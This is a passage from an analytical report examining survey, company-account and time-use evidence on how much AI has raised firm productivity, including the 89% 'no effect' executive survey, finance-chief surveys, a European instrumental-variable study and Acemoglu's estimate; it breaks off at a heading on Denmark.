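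The report provides some evidence that, by mid-2025, few of the organisations the team spoke to had a custom AI project with a marked effect on productivity or profit. This matters because companies had expected a lot from such projects. But the report cannot show how many companies got nothing from AI, because the 5% figure leaves out chatbots and private use, and treats companies that never tried a custom tool the same as those whose tool failed. The executive survey has a far better sample for judging how many firms noticed an effect, but it covers sales per employee rather than profit.

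## What the survey of 6,000 executives asked and found

The 89% in the news stories comes from one multiple-choice question that Yotzov and colleagues asked senior executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. The researchers estimated from the answers that AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29% over the previous three years. The executives expected it to add 1.4% over the next three.

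These figures come from the March 2026 revision of *Firm Data on AI*, which NBER was still distributing in late August. The research teams plan to repeat the questions twice a year from 2026. Only the UK team had asked the questions before, in early 2025, so the other three countries have no earlier results for comparison.

### Who answered

Each team added the AI questions to a panel of firms it already surveyed regularly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta has run the US panel since 2014 and gets about 1,000 responses a month. The Bank of England's panel started in 2016 and covers firms with at least ten employees. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, received answers from about 2,500 firms, and Macquarie University received answers from 602 Australian firms.

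It is hard to make sure that real executives are answering. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of the respondents to paid online surveys of specific groups were impostors. For the US and UK panels, recruiters phone each person to confirm their job and company, and neither team pays for answers. The German team drew its sample from the official business register. The Australian panel seems to pay respondents, since the February version of the paper mentions checks for false answers there rather than a policy of not paying.

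Nearly two thirds of respondents in the UK panel are finance directors, who know the accounts well but may rarely see how a sales team writes its emails. About 70% of the US respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers, so "executives" is a slightly imprecise term for the rest.

The 89% is also a weighted average. In the US, UK and German results, firms with more employees count for more, while the Australian results count every firm equally. The overall figure averages the four countries by number of responses, which gives Germany more influence than the US. This hardly affects the results for the past three years, because firms in the three larger countries gave similar answers, but it does affect the forecasts.

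| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
| Respondents' own use of AI, hours a week | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| No effect on productivity, past three years | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| No effect on employment, past three years | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% | Over 90% |
| Average effect on productivity, past three years | +0.24% | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.49% | +0.29% |
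| Average effect on employment, past three years | −0.09% | −0.14% | +0.07% | +0.32% | 0.00% |
| Expected effect on productivity, next three years | +2.25% | +1.86% | +0.87% | +0.92% | +1.44% |
| Expected effect on employment, next three years | −1.19% | −1.36% | −0.06% | +0.05% | −0.68% |

Australia had the lowest share of firms using AI but the highest share reporting an effect. The difference may be real, or it may reflect the Australian panel, which is the smallest and newest of the four and the only one that weights all firms equally regardless of size.

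The February and March versions of the paper by Yotzov and colleagues give the same country figures for past effects, so only the wording changed when the abstract went from "over 80%" to "nine-in-ten". The revision also dropped a claim to be "the first representative international data on firm-level AI use". The Atlanta Fed issued its own edition on 24 March with the old abstract, so both wordings remained in use.

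### What counted as a productivity effect

The productivity question was about the "volume of sales per employee". Executives could choose no impact, a gain of less or more than 5%, or a loss of less or more than 5%. The question about the number of employees had the same choices.

This wording leaves out several kinds of benefit. Volume means the quantity sold, so a consultancy that charges more for better reports has no gain to declare. Most cost savings do not count either. In the MIT NANDA report, the clearest profits came from cancelling contracts with outside suppliers. A company that did this could save millions of dollars a year with the same sales and the same number of employees, so its finance director could truthfully report no impact on sales per employee.

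Sales per employee can rise only if sales grow relative to the workforce. More than 90% of executives said that AI had not changed how many people they employed, so at those firms it could raise sales per employee only by increasing sales. If an accounts department uses AI to close the books in three days instead of five, but nobody leaves and no customer buys more, the correct answer to the productivity question is "no impact". The 89% figure therefore suggests that faster work had seldom led to higher sales or a smaller workforce, but it is poor evidence that AI failed to speed up work.

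The survey also covered more kinds of AI than the 2023 experiments, which studied chatbots. Executives picked from a list that included machine learning for data or images, the creation of visual content, robotics and autonomous vehicles, so some of their answers were presumably about warehouse robots. While 69% of firms used at least one item on the list, only 41% used large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) to generate text.

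Other surveys find far fewer firms using AI. The US Census Bureau's figure was 18% in December 2025, compared with 78% in the Atlanta Fed's panel. Some of the difference comes from weighting, since larger firms are more likely to use AI and count for more in the panel. The wording of the question also matters. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that the Census figure rose from about 10% to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, rather than only in producing goods and services. Yotzov and colleagues also argued in February that the people who fill in the Census form are typically not executives and may not know what their firm uses. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that 18% of businesses with ten or more employees used large language models in June 2026. The 69% is best read as the share of firms, weighted towards large ones,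 that use some form of AI somewhere in the business.

The executives themselves used AI sparingly. In a typical working week, 28% did not use it at all and another 41% used it for up to an hour. But their use was growing quickly. In the UK panel, the share who never used it fell from 45% in early 2025 to 25% by the following winter.

### How five answers became 0.29%

The executives had only picked categories, so Yotzov and colleagues assigned numbers to the answers to calculate an average. They counted every small effect as 2.5%, the middle of the range from zero to 5%, and every large one as 7.5%. They counted answers of no impact as zero and losses as negative numbers.

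Several combinations of answers would produce 0.29%. For example, 7.7% of firms could report a small gain, 1.8% a large gain and 1.5% a small loss. If small gains and losses count as 2.5% and large gains as 7.5%, the small gains minus the small losses contribute 0.155% (6.2% × 2.5%) and the large gains contribute 0.135% (1.8% × 7.5%), for a total of 0.29%.

The table shows how this average and the forecast for the next three years change if the two values change. The forecast uses the published shares of firms expecting small gains (25%) and large gains (12%), and treats the remaining 3% as expecting small losses.

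| Value of a small effect | Value of a large effect | Average gain, past three years | Average gain, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.15% | 0.8% |
| 2.5% (used in the paper) | 7.5% (used in the paper) | 0.29% | 1.4% |
| 4% | 10% | 0.43% | 2.1% |

The 0.29% average is therefore not precise to two decimal places, but it would stay well below 1% under any reasonable value for the small category. The large category could introduce a bigger error because it has no upper limit. If AI had doubled sales per employee at one firm in 200, the method would still have recorded that firm's gain as 7.5%. Counting it as 100% would raise the average to about 0.75%. The method could miss a few very large gains in this way, although an error of that size would require one executive in 200 to have credible grounds for attributing a doubling to AI.

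The average is also a poor guide to the typical firm, because most firms reported no effect. The 0.29% average across all firms is equivalent to an average net gain of about 2.6% among the 11% that reported an effect. UK firms reported average gains of 0.8% in information and communications and 0.5% in professional and scientific services, but none in construction. Philip Bunn, a co-author at the Bank of England, headed a slide of the results "little impact", which is more accurate than the "no impact" in some headlines.

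### Firms that used AI

The 89% of firms that reported no effect include those that had no AI. If only firms with AI reported an effect, then 11 of every 69 did, or about 16%. The average gain among all firms with AI would then be 0.42%, compared with 0.29% across all firms.

The same calculation gives 12% of users in the US, 14% in Germany, 15% in the UK and 36% in Australia. These shares include the firms that reported a loss.

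Leaving out firms without AI changes the result only modestly, and using a narrower definition of AI does not change it much more. Even if all the firms that reported an effect were among the 41% that used AI to generate text, about 73% of that group would still have reported no effect.

Timing may explain more, because the question covered three years and many firms had not used AI for that long. Adoption in the UK panel was 61% in February–April 2025 and 71% the next winter, which suggests that about one in seven UK users had started within the year. A firm that bought its first chatbot subscriptions in September 2025 had only a few months to notice a change. The answers are also almost a year old, and adoption was still rising when the teams collected them, so the share of firms with an effect may well be higher today.

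### What executives and employees expected

About 60% of executives predicted that AI would have no effect on productivity over the next three years, 25% expected a gain of less than 5%, and 12% expected a larger gain. The average forecast was a gain of 1.4%, which is about five times the reported past gain but less than 0.5% a year. More than 60% of the forecast gain comes from the 12% who expected the larger gain.

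The average would be higher if it reflected the size of the four countries. The US has about 160 million of their 250 million workers but supplied only about a sixth of the answers, and its executives gave the highest forecast, 2.3%. Weighting each country by its workforce gives a forecast of about 1.9%. The same problem affects the paper's estimate that AI will reduce employment at existing firms by 1.75 million jobs by 2028. Yotzov and colleagues applied the average cut of 0.7% to all 250 million workers, but the 1.2% cut that US executives expect would by itself mean about 1.9 million fewer jobs in the US.

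Much of the expected gain in sales per employee comes from having fewer employees. Across the four countries, executives expected employment to fall by 0.7% and output to rise by 0.8%. In the UK, they expected 1.4% fewer employees and only 0.5% more output, so about three quarters of the productivity gain there would come from a smaller workforce. Some UK executives told the Bank of England that around two thirds of these cuts would come from hiring fewer people rather than from more people leaving.

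During 2025, UK executives raised their forecast for productivity gains from 1.5% in the spring to 1.9% by the winter, and their expected cut in employment from 0.8% to 1.4%. Nobody can check these forecasts yet, because even the earliest runs until 2028. Small gains now and larger ones expected later would fit ordinary optimism just as well as the productivity J-curve, the idea that measured productivity stalls while firms make unmeasured investments in a new technology and rises afterwards.

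In December 2025, the researchers also put the questions to around 3,000 US employees, who did not necessarily work at the firms in the executive panel. They used generative AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week. They thought AI had raised their employers' sales per worker by 0.49% over three years, about twice the 0.24% that US executives reported. They expected a gain of 0.9% over the next three years, compared with the executives' 2.3%. They also expected AI to increase employment by about 0.5%, while US executives expected a cut of 1.2%.

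Few employees know their employer's sales per worker, so their answers are weak evidence about productivity. They are still a useful check on the idea that executives are too far from the work to see AI's effects. Employees put the gain for the whole firm at about half a percent, closer to the executives' answer than to any of the gains in the experiments.

### Whether executives can see what AI did

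Executives answering the productivity question have to estimate a number that doesn't appear in their firm's accounts. A single firm's sales also change by far more than the effects in question. In the paper's charts, annual sales growth differs between UK firms by tens of percentage points. Executives would not notice a gain of 0.3% over three years among changes of that size, and many would reasonably answer "no impact" even if the gain were 1% or 2%.

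The possible error is large compared with the reported average of 0.29% but small compared with the gains measured in the experiments. If every executive who answered "no impact" had overlooked a gain of 0.5%, the true average would be about 0.7%. If each had overlooked 2%, it would be about 2.1%. An overlooked gain of 40% is implausible, because a firm with 100 employees would be selling as much as 140 used to. Its finance director would certainly notice, but might credit something other than AI.

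Separating AI's effect from everything else that moves sales remains difficult even when the effect is large. If sales per employee rise by 6% in a year when a company launches a product, closes a weak branch and gives its staff a chatbot, the finance director can't tell how much of the rise came from the chatbot. Estimates of AI's share can be too high or too low, although the survey by Sparks, Meyer and colleagues suggests they tend to be too high. In August 2026, Mark Ma reported in Fortune that managers' optimism about AI had no measurable link to productivity. The difficulty of isolating AI's effect applies equally to *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives.

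Comparing firms with and without AI would avoid relying on executives' judgement, but it could not show whether AI made the firms more productive. In the UK panel, a firm with twice the labour productivity of another was about four percentage points more likely to use AI. Firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025 were also slightly more likely to use it. AI may have helped these firms, or productive firms may have more money and better managers to introduce it.

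Yotzov and colleagues defend the survey mainly by showing that the panels have been reliable on other subjects. Over ten years, sales and employment growth in the US and UK panels rose and fell with the national figures. UK executives' reports of their sales and staff also matched their companies' published accounts. Firms that predicted faster growth did grow faster over the following year, which the researchers take as a reason to trust the forecasts about AI.

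These checks establish that the respondents know their businesses and that the panels follow the economy. They are good evidence against the suspicion that the sample is unrepresentative or that the executives guessed. But some of the checks are weaker than they look. For the comparison with national figures, the researchers rescaled the panel data to have the same average and variability as the official series. The charts therefore show that the panels match the timing of booms and slumps, but cannot show whether they match the level of growth.

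The forecasts were informative but not especially accurate. UK firms that predicted sales growth ten percentage points higher than other firms did grew about five points faster on average, and the equivalent figure for employment was just under five. It therefore makes sense to roughly halve the differences between firms' forecasts. The fit is looser than the paper's description of the forecasts as "accurate" suggests. Both this test and the comparison with national figures cover only the US and the UK, but Germany and Australia supplied about half of the answers on AI.

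More importantly, the checks test a different skill. A finance director can know last year's sales exactly and predict next year's fairly well without knowing why sales changed. To validate the answers about AI in the same way, the researchers would need to know AI's actual effect on some of the firms, which no official series records. The questions also differ in format. *The Decision Maker Panel* (2025), a guide to the UK survey, lists asking firms for precise numbers among the survey's main strengths. The AI questions offered five broad categories, presumably because few executives could have given a precise number.

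The answers about employment are easier to believe than those about productivity, because executives know why they hired or didn't hire people, but may not know how AI affected sales. A much larger survey by the US Census Bureau gave a similar result. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of businesses told the Bureau between November 2025 and February 2026 that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. Among the rest, increases were slightly more common than decreases. The Census survey is only partial support, because it covered a shorter period and far fewer of its businesses used AI.

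National statistics are the best outside check on the executives' productivity estimate because they do not depend on what executives believe about AI. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board examined them in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) and concluded that AI's effect on US productivity growth appeared small so far. They attributed a recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes that were at work before generative AI spread. National figures are too noisy to distinguish a gain of 0.3% over three years from one of zero or 1%, so they cannot confirm the executives' estimate, but they make it unlikely that most firms had a large gain that their executives missed.

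## Other firm-level surveys and company accounts

In another survey of US executives from the same winter, Baslandze and colleagues asked nearly 750 of them, mostly finance chiefs, what AI had done to their firms in 2025. On average, the executives thought it had raised output per worker by 1.8% that year, compared with the 0.29% over three years that Yotzov and colleagues reported. The executives expected a gain of 3.0% in 2026.

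Other economists have looked for AI's effect in company accounts. Their results range from a 4% gain at European firms that adopted AI to no clear pattern among the largest US companies.

### What the finance chiefs reported

Baslandze and colleagues estimated productivity gains in two ways. They asked directly how AI had changed output per worker, and they also calculated an "implied" gain in revenue per employee by subtracting the percentage change in employment that firms attributed to AI from the percentage change in revenue. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 3% and left its number of employees unchanged, the implied gain would be 3%. If the firm also cut its staff by 3%, the implied gain would be 6%.

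The implied gain averaged 0.6% in 2025, a third of the gain in the direct answers. For 2026, the implied gain was 1.8%, compared with a direct forecast of 3.0%.

The next table separates firms with at least 500 employees from smaller ones. Its last row shows the change in revenue minus the change in employment.

| Average effect of AI | Large firms, 2025 | Small firms, 2025 | Large firms, 2026 (expected) | Small firms, 2026 (expected) |
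|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker (direct answer) | +2.1% | +1.7% | +3.1% | +3.0% |
| Revenue | +1.0% | +0.5% | +1.8% | +1.8% |
| Employment | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.1% |
| Implied gain in revenue per employee | +1.0% | +0.5% | +2.5% | +1.7% |

Large and small firms expected AI to add the same amount to their revenue in 2026. The larger implied gain at large firms comes from the jobs they planned to cut.

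Differences between industries were also modest. Implied gains in 2025 were about 0.8% in finance and other services that employ many graduates, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and services such as retail and hospitality. Executives in finance and the other graduate-heavy services expected gains of more than 2% in 2026.

The median firm had 118 employees, spent about $2,000 on AI in 2025 and planned to spend $35,000 in 2026. *AI, productivity, and work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues) described adoption as "broad but shallow" because most of the money went on subscriptions, services and training. Firms that spent anything on AI had implied gains about one percentage point higher than firms that spent nothing. But among the firms that spent money, those with bigger budgets did not clearly have bigger gains in 2025. Cheap subscriptions may bring most of the benefit, or executives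 who have paid for AI may be more likely to credit it with improvements.

The implied gain was much smaller than the reported one, and Baslandze and colleagues think this is because revenue arrives late and better quality does not raise it immediately. They note that in each sector the gain reported for 2025 roughly equals the implied gain for 2026, as if sales followed a year behind the work. But the 2026 figure is a forecast, so the match may only mean that executives expect sales to catch up. The researchers also accept that optimism can influence the answers.

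Sparks, Meyer and their coauthors call the implied gain "measured", but it relies on executives' estimates of how much AI had changed their firms' revenue, not on company accounts. Estimating that change is no easier than estimating AI's effect on productivity. The gap shows that executives' answers are not very consistent, but not which answer is closer to the truth. It is therefore weaker evidence that executives overstate AI's effects than the word "measured" suggests.

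### Why the two surveys leave different impressions

Brent Meyer of the Atlanta Fed co-wrote both papers, and Baslandze and colleagues consider the two sets of results consistent, with small effects so far and moderate ones expected. The table compares the US answers.

| | Survey of 6,000 executives, US firms | Finance chiefs, direct answer | Finance chiefs, implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Volume of sales per employee | Output per worker | Revenue per employee |
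| Period | Past three years | Past 12 months | Past 12 months |
| Firms with no gain | At least 91% | Between 50% and 75% | Between 75% and 90% |
| Average gain | 0.24% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Expected gain | 2.25% over three years | 3.0% over one year | 1.8% over one year |

The shares for the finance chiefs follow from the percentiles that Baslandze and colleagues published. The median executive reported no gain in output per worker, and there was no implied gain even at the 75th percentile. With different headlines, newspapers could have reported that at least half of US finance chiefs saw no productivity gain from AI in 2025, and described the survey by Yotzov and colleagues as evidence of a small positive effect.

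Neither the headlines nor the periods explain why the averages differ. The past three years include the past 12 months, so the gain over three years should normally be larger.

Most of the difference probably comes from the wording of the question. A finance chief might well count faster bookkeeping as higher output per worker, even if the firm sold nothing more. When Baslandze and colleagues switched from output per worker to revenue per employee, the average fell from 1.8% to 0.6% among largely the same executives. That switch removes about three quarters of the difference between 1.8% and the 0.24% for US firms in the larger survey. Prices may explain some of the rest, because higher prices raise revenue but not the volume of sales.

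The answer format had a smaller effect. Baslandze and colleagues offered a 1% to 5% band for small gains and counted it as 3%, while Yotzov and colleagues offered "less than 5%" and counted it as 2.5%. Using the lower value would reduce the implied gain to roughly 0.5%. Baslandze and colleagues also left out executives who were unsure, but counting every missing answer as zero would lower the 1.8% only to 1.7%.

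Weighting the firms differently hardly changes the results either. The 1.8% figure counts every firm equally, whereas Yotzov and colleagues gave larger US firms more weight. When Baslandze and colleagues weighted their survey answers to match the US economy, the reported gain was 1.7% and the implied gain was still 0.6%.

The sample could account for part of what remains. About 24% of the finance chiefs on the main panel answered, or 45% of those who had taken part in any of its surveys in the previous two years. Executives interested in AI may have been more willing to complete a long questionnaire about it. But only 59% of the firms had spent money on AI in 2025, so the sample was not limited to enthusiasts.

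### Separating AI from the firms that choose it

Company accounts record a firm's sales and employment regardless of what its managers think of AI, but they do not show what caused a change. In the UK panel, firms that used AI tended to be more productive, so a simple comparison with firms that did not use it would count any advantage they already had as an effect of AI.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares large US companies between 2016 and 2025 and finds that deeper use of AI was not consistently associated with higher revenue per employee. One explanation is that the gains had not yet arrived. Another is that, outside the technology sector, firms with less productive employees find AI more attractive. In that case, AI could be helping these firms even if they still look less productive than their competitors.

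*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for Europe. The researchers work at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm. They combined an annual survey of about 12,000 EU firms and 800 US firms with the firms' financial statements.

The researchers matched each European firm with US firms of the same sector and size and with similar innovation, investment, management and financing. They then used the share of those US firms that had adopted AI to predict adoption by the European firm. An exceptionally good manager at a European firm may lead it to adopt AI and also make it more productive, but she has no influence on similar firms in the US, so the US share should not reflect the European firm's own peculiarities.

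The final step divides the difference in productivity by the difference in AI use. In an invented example, European firms whose US counterparts use a lot of AI are 20 percentage points more likely to use it than other European firms, and are 0.8% more productive on average. If AI is the only reason for the difference in productivity, the additional 20 AI users in every 100 firms produced all of it, so they must have gained 4% each on average (0.8% divided by 0.2). Economists call this an instrumental variable method, and the US adoption share is the instrument.

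Using their real data, Aldasoro and colleagues also found a 4% productivity gain, concentrated in medium-sized and large firms. Employment did not fall, and workers at firms with AI earned higher wages.

The weak point is the assumption that AI is the only reason for the difference. Aldasoro and colleagues matched firms partly on innovation and management, so an innovative European firm is paired with innovative US firms, which probably use more AI. But innovative firms may be more productive with or without AI. In the invented example, if innovation alone made the first group 0.4% more productive, half of the estimated 4% would not be due to AI, because dividing by 0.2 multiplies any such error by five.

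The researchers controlled for differences between countries, sectors and years and for some financial characteristics, which should remove part of the problem. In a column that a reader quoted under Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* (2026), they also argued that US firms face different laws and policies, so their AI adoption reflects the technology and not conditions in Europe. They reported tests in which the matched firms were almost identical, which shows that the matching worked but not that the characteristics used for matching affect productivity only through AI.

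The method therefore accounts fairly well for traits specific to one European firm, but less well for advantages that a type of firm shares on both sides of the Atlantic. The 4% is stronger evidence than a simple comparison would provide, but weaker than a trial that randomly assigns AI to firms.

The 4% estimate is also closer to the executive survey's result than it looks. It is a higher level of productivity at firms with AI, not 4% annual growth. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, 45% of firms with more than 250 employees used AI, compared with 24% of those with 10 to 49. If about a third of firms used it, a 4% gain at each would average 1.3% across all firms. This is still more than four times the 0.29% in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, but small enough for many executives to overlook. The European survey also counts big data analytics together with AI, so the 4% is weak evidence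 about chatbots in particular.

The studies disagree more clearly about where the gains come from. The European paper *AI adoption, productivity and employment* attributes them to capital deepening, meaning that each worker has more equipment or software to work with. Its abstract notes in support that employment did not fall. That rules out job cuts as the source of the gain, but workers could also have become more productive with the same capital. Baslandze and colleagues estimated that capital deepening explained only about 15% of the implied gain at US firms, because most of them rented AI through subscriptions and bought little equipment.

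Training seems to matter too. According to Slashdot's summary of the European results, an extra percentage point of spending on workforce training increased AI's effect by 5.9%, and an extra point on software and data increased it by 2.4%. Read literally, these are small changes, since the extra training would raise a 4% gain to just over 4.2%.

*Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, a study of Irish firms from 2013 to 2024, compares changes in productivity at firms that adopted AI with changes at similar firms that did not. This removes any constant advantage the adopters had, but it cannot separate the effect of AI from that of another change in the same year, such as hiring a better chief executive. The average gains were small, slow to appear and short-lived, although some groups of firms gained more and sooner.

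Mark Ma and colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews, thousands of financial reports and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs at US public companies over five years, as Ma explained in Fortune. They found no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and productivity, but a strong link between productivity and employees' feelings about AI, as expressed on the review site Glassdoor. This is a reason to be careful with any survey of managers, although being optimistic about AI is not the same as estimating its effect last year.

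Ma argues that layoffs blamed on AI turn employees against the technology, which cancels out efficiency gains. The evidence is an association, and causation could also run the other way. People at a productive, growing company have less reason to fear for their jobs, so they may write more favorably about AI.

### Profit, revenue and output

In August 2026 the consultancy McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 37% of companies saw some effect of AI on operating profit, which is revenue minus running costs, before interest and tax. The share had not grown since its previous survey. It is more than three times the 11% of firms that reported an effect on productivity in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The surveys questioned different companies, and AI can change a company's profit without changing its productivity.

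A hypothetical company with 100 employees has $20 million in revenue and $18 million in costs, so its profit is $2 million. The table shows what three possible effects of AI would do to the company if nothing else changed.

| Effect of AI | Quantity sold per employee | Revenue per employee | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company cancels a supplier contract worth $400,000 | No change | No change | +20% |
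| Staff produce and sell 10% more, but competition cuts prices by 10% | +10% | −1% | −10% |
| Customers pay 5% more for better work | No change | +5% | +50% |

The survey by Yotzov and colleagues would record only the case in which prices fell. The implied gain that Baslandze and colleagues calculated would be positive only when customers paid more. A question about profit would capture all three cases, but it would show the company doing worse in the one case where its staff produced more. Percentage changes in profit are also much larger, because profit is a small difference between two large numbers, revenue and costs.

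Revenue per employee can rise even when the work does not improve. If the company moved the work of ten employees to a contractor at the same cost, its revenue per employee would rise by 11% while its profit stayed the same. An expensive AI software licence, by contrast, lowers profit but does not change revenue per employee.

In the survey of finance chiefs, implied gains were most consistently linked to buying AI to improve products and reach customers, and had no clear link to buying it to cut labour costs. Some of the new customers may come from rivals, but Baslandze and colleagues asked executives only about their own firm's use of AI, so a rival's finance chief would have no reason to report the lost sales. Adding up the answers could therefore overstate the gain for the economy.

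## How time saved by workers becomes output for a firm

When an employee saves an hour with AI, the firm gains only if the hour goes into something useful. The employee might finish another customer's order, but might also clear out old email or take a longer lunch. Executives' reports and company accounts can at best show the firm's final gain. Estimating how much of the potential gain was lost requires data on how long people use AI, how much time it saves them and what they do with the saved time.

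### The arithmetic

A rough estimate of a firm's gain in output comes from multiplying three numbers:

share of working hours spent with AI × time saved per hour with AI × pass-through

The share of working hours spent using AI is an average across all employees, including those who never use it. The time saved per hour is the extra time the same work would have taken without AI. If a worker does in one hour with AI what would otherwise take 1.4 hours, the time saved is 0.4 hours. Pass-through is the share of the saved time that becomes additional output of the usual value.

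In December 2025, US employees told Yotzov and colleagues that they used generative AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If they do in each of those hours what would take 1.4 hours without AI, the average employee saves 0.72 hours (43 minutes) a week, or 1.8% of the week. If half of that time becomes extra output, the firm's output rises by about 0.9%.

The 1.8-hour average already includes people who never use AI as zeros, so multiplying the result by the share of employees who use it would be a mistake. If 45% of employees accounted for all the AI use, each of them would use it for four hours and save 4% of the week, and the average saving across all employees would still be 1.8%.

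A gain of 0.9% is about three times the 0.29% that executives reported. The table shows how the result changes with other inputs.

| Hours with AI per week | Ordinary hours of work done in one hour with AI | Time saved, as share of the week | Pass-through | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.8% | 50% | 0.9% |
| 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.8% | 100% | 1.8% |
| 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.8% | 16% | 0.3% |
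| 1.8 | 1.15 | 0.7% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 1.8 | 2 | 4.5% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 10% | 50% | 5% |

A gain of 0.3% appears twice, once because the firm loses most of the saved time and once because AI saves little time to begin with, so the executives' average could reflect either cause. That average also includes robots and other kinds of AI, and it leaves out any extra work that the firm did not sell.

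The gain in a firm's output depends most on how many hours employees use AI. If they use it for 1.8 hours a week, a tool that doubled their speed could raise output by at most 4.5%. A tool that let them do 1.4 hours of work in an hour would raise output by 40% only if they used it in every working hour and wasted none of the time they saved.

The calculation is only a guide, because it leaves out better quality, new products and cheaper suppliers. It also treats every hour as equally valuable, although an hour of a senior lawyer's time is usually worth more to a firm than a trainee's.

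### How much time US workers save

Bick, Blandin and Deming publish the most regular US figures in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a quarterly series based on a national online survey. They ask people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. With non-users counted as zero, the estimated time saved was 1.4% of all working hours at the end of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

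By then, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and it assisted with 6.3% of all working hours, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Dividing the 2.2% time saving by 6.3% gives about 21 minutes saved per assisted hour, so each assisted hour did the work of about 1.34 unassisted hours. Slashdot's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* quoted a similar earlier result from the same survey, a 33% gain in productivity per hour of use. The 1.4 in the example is therefore slightly high, but the hours of use are low by mid-2026 standards. With a pass-through of one half, the US figures would give a gain of 1.1%.

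The saving per user seems to have changed very little. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* that users saved 5.4% of their working hours. If users and non-users work similar hours, the figures for mid-2026 imply about 5.5%. Most of the growth in total time saved since the earlier report has therefore come from new users, even though the models improved a lot. The survey may miss some of the improvement, because its highest answer, "more than 4 additional hours", covers both someone who saves five hours a week and someone who saves 15.

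The time saved also does not rise in proportion to AI use. In the same 2025 post for the St. Louis Fed, people in information services used AI for 14.0% of their hours and saved 2.6%, or about 11 minutes per hour of use. People in leisure, accommodation and other services used it for 2.3% of their hours and saved 0.6%, or about 16 minutes per hour of use. People probably start with the tasks that AI helps with most, so a firm that doubled its use of AI probably would not double the time it saves.

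Bick and colleagues combined the 5.4% with data on wages and hours in a standard model of the economy, and estimated that AI had made the whole workforce 1.1% more productive. This estimate is best read as the gain if people put the saved time into work of similar value. The survey question does not measure whether they did.

A comparison of industries offers weak evidence that time saved by workers becomes output. SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* describes a St. Louis Fed analysis in which industries that saved one percentage point more time had productivity growth 2.7 points further above their pre-pandemic trend. The correlation was only 0.32, and the researchers did not present it as proof of cause. The effect is also too large for saved time alone to explain, because saving 1% of hours can add only about 1% to output even if workers spend all the saved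 time working. The industries that adopted AI fastest may have had other reasons for faster productivity growth.

In this group's newest study, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did regularly and which they did with AI. In August 2026 the researchers described AI use as "widespread but shallow". People used AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but for most of those tasks, fewer than half of the workers who could have used it did.

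The share of working hours spent with AI could therefore grow a lot without better models if more people used AI the way some of their colleagues already do. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers use AI less than expected because of modest technical skills and rules on privacy and compliance. Lack of training may also limit use. A Boston Consulting Group survey, cited by aleximas in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, found that only 36% of workers felt properly trained to use AI. But some non-users may have tried AI and found that it did little for them, and they would save less time than current users do if they took it up again.

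### Acemoglu's estimate for the economy

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu similarly based his forecast for the US economy on the share of tasks that AI would affect within ten years, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

For the share of tasks, he started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of the economy's work, by value. He assumed that using AI would be profitable within ten years for about 23% of that work, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. For the cost saving, he averaged the results of early experiments, including the writing experiment by Noy and Zhang and the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and got about 27% of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%, his upper estimate for the rise in total factor productivity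 over the whole decade.

This formula assumes that the labour and capital AI frees are put to other uses, so it has no term for wasted time. Acemoglu's estimate is low because the share of tasks affected is small, not because he expects firms to waste what they save.

Acemoglu's critics mostly accept his formula but dispute the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into the same formula and got a gain of between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, with a middle value of 0.68. Acemoglu's estimate works out to less than 0.07 points a year. The 23% is the easiest input to dispute because it comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology with different costs. The cost savings come from experiments with early tools far weaker than current ones. Critics also object that the main estimate leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which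 could matter more than doing existing work more cheaply. Acemoglu discusses new tasks but doubts they would add much within ten years.

The US survey partly supports the critics. AI already assisted with 6.3% of working hours in mid-2026, while Acemoglu expected it to affect 4.6% of tasks within a decade. A share of hours is not quite the same as a share of tasks, but his figure no longer looks like an upper limit.

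The comparison of gains is less clear because it depends on how much of the saved time becomes output. Labour receives about 60% of US income, so saving 2.2% of working hours could raise total factor productivity by about 1.3% if all of that time became output. This is about twice Acemoglu's estimate for the full ten years. If only half became output, the gain would be about 0.65%, close to his estimate. Both figures rely on workers' own reports of the time they saved.

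### Pay and hours in Denmark

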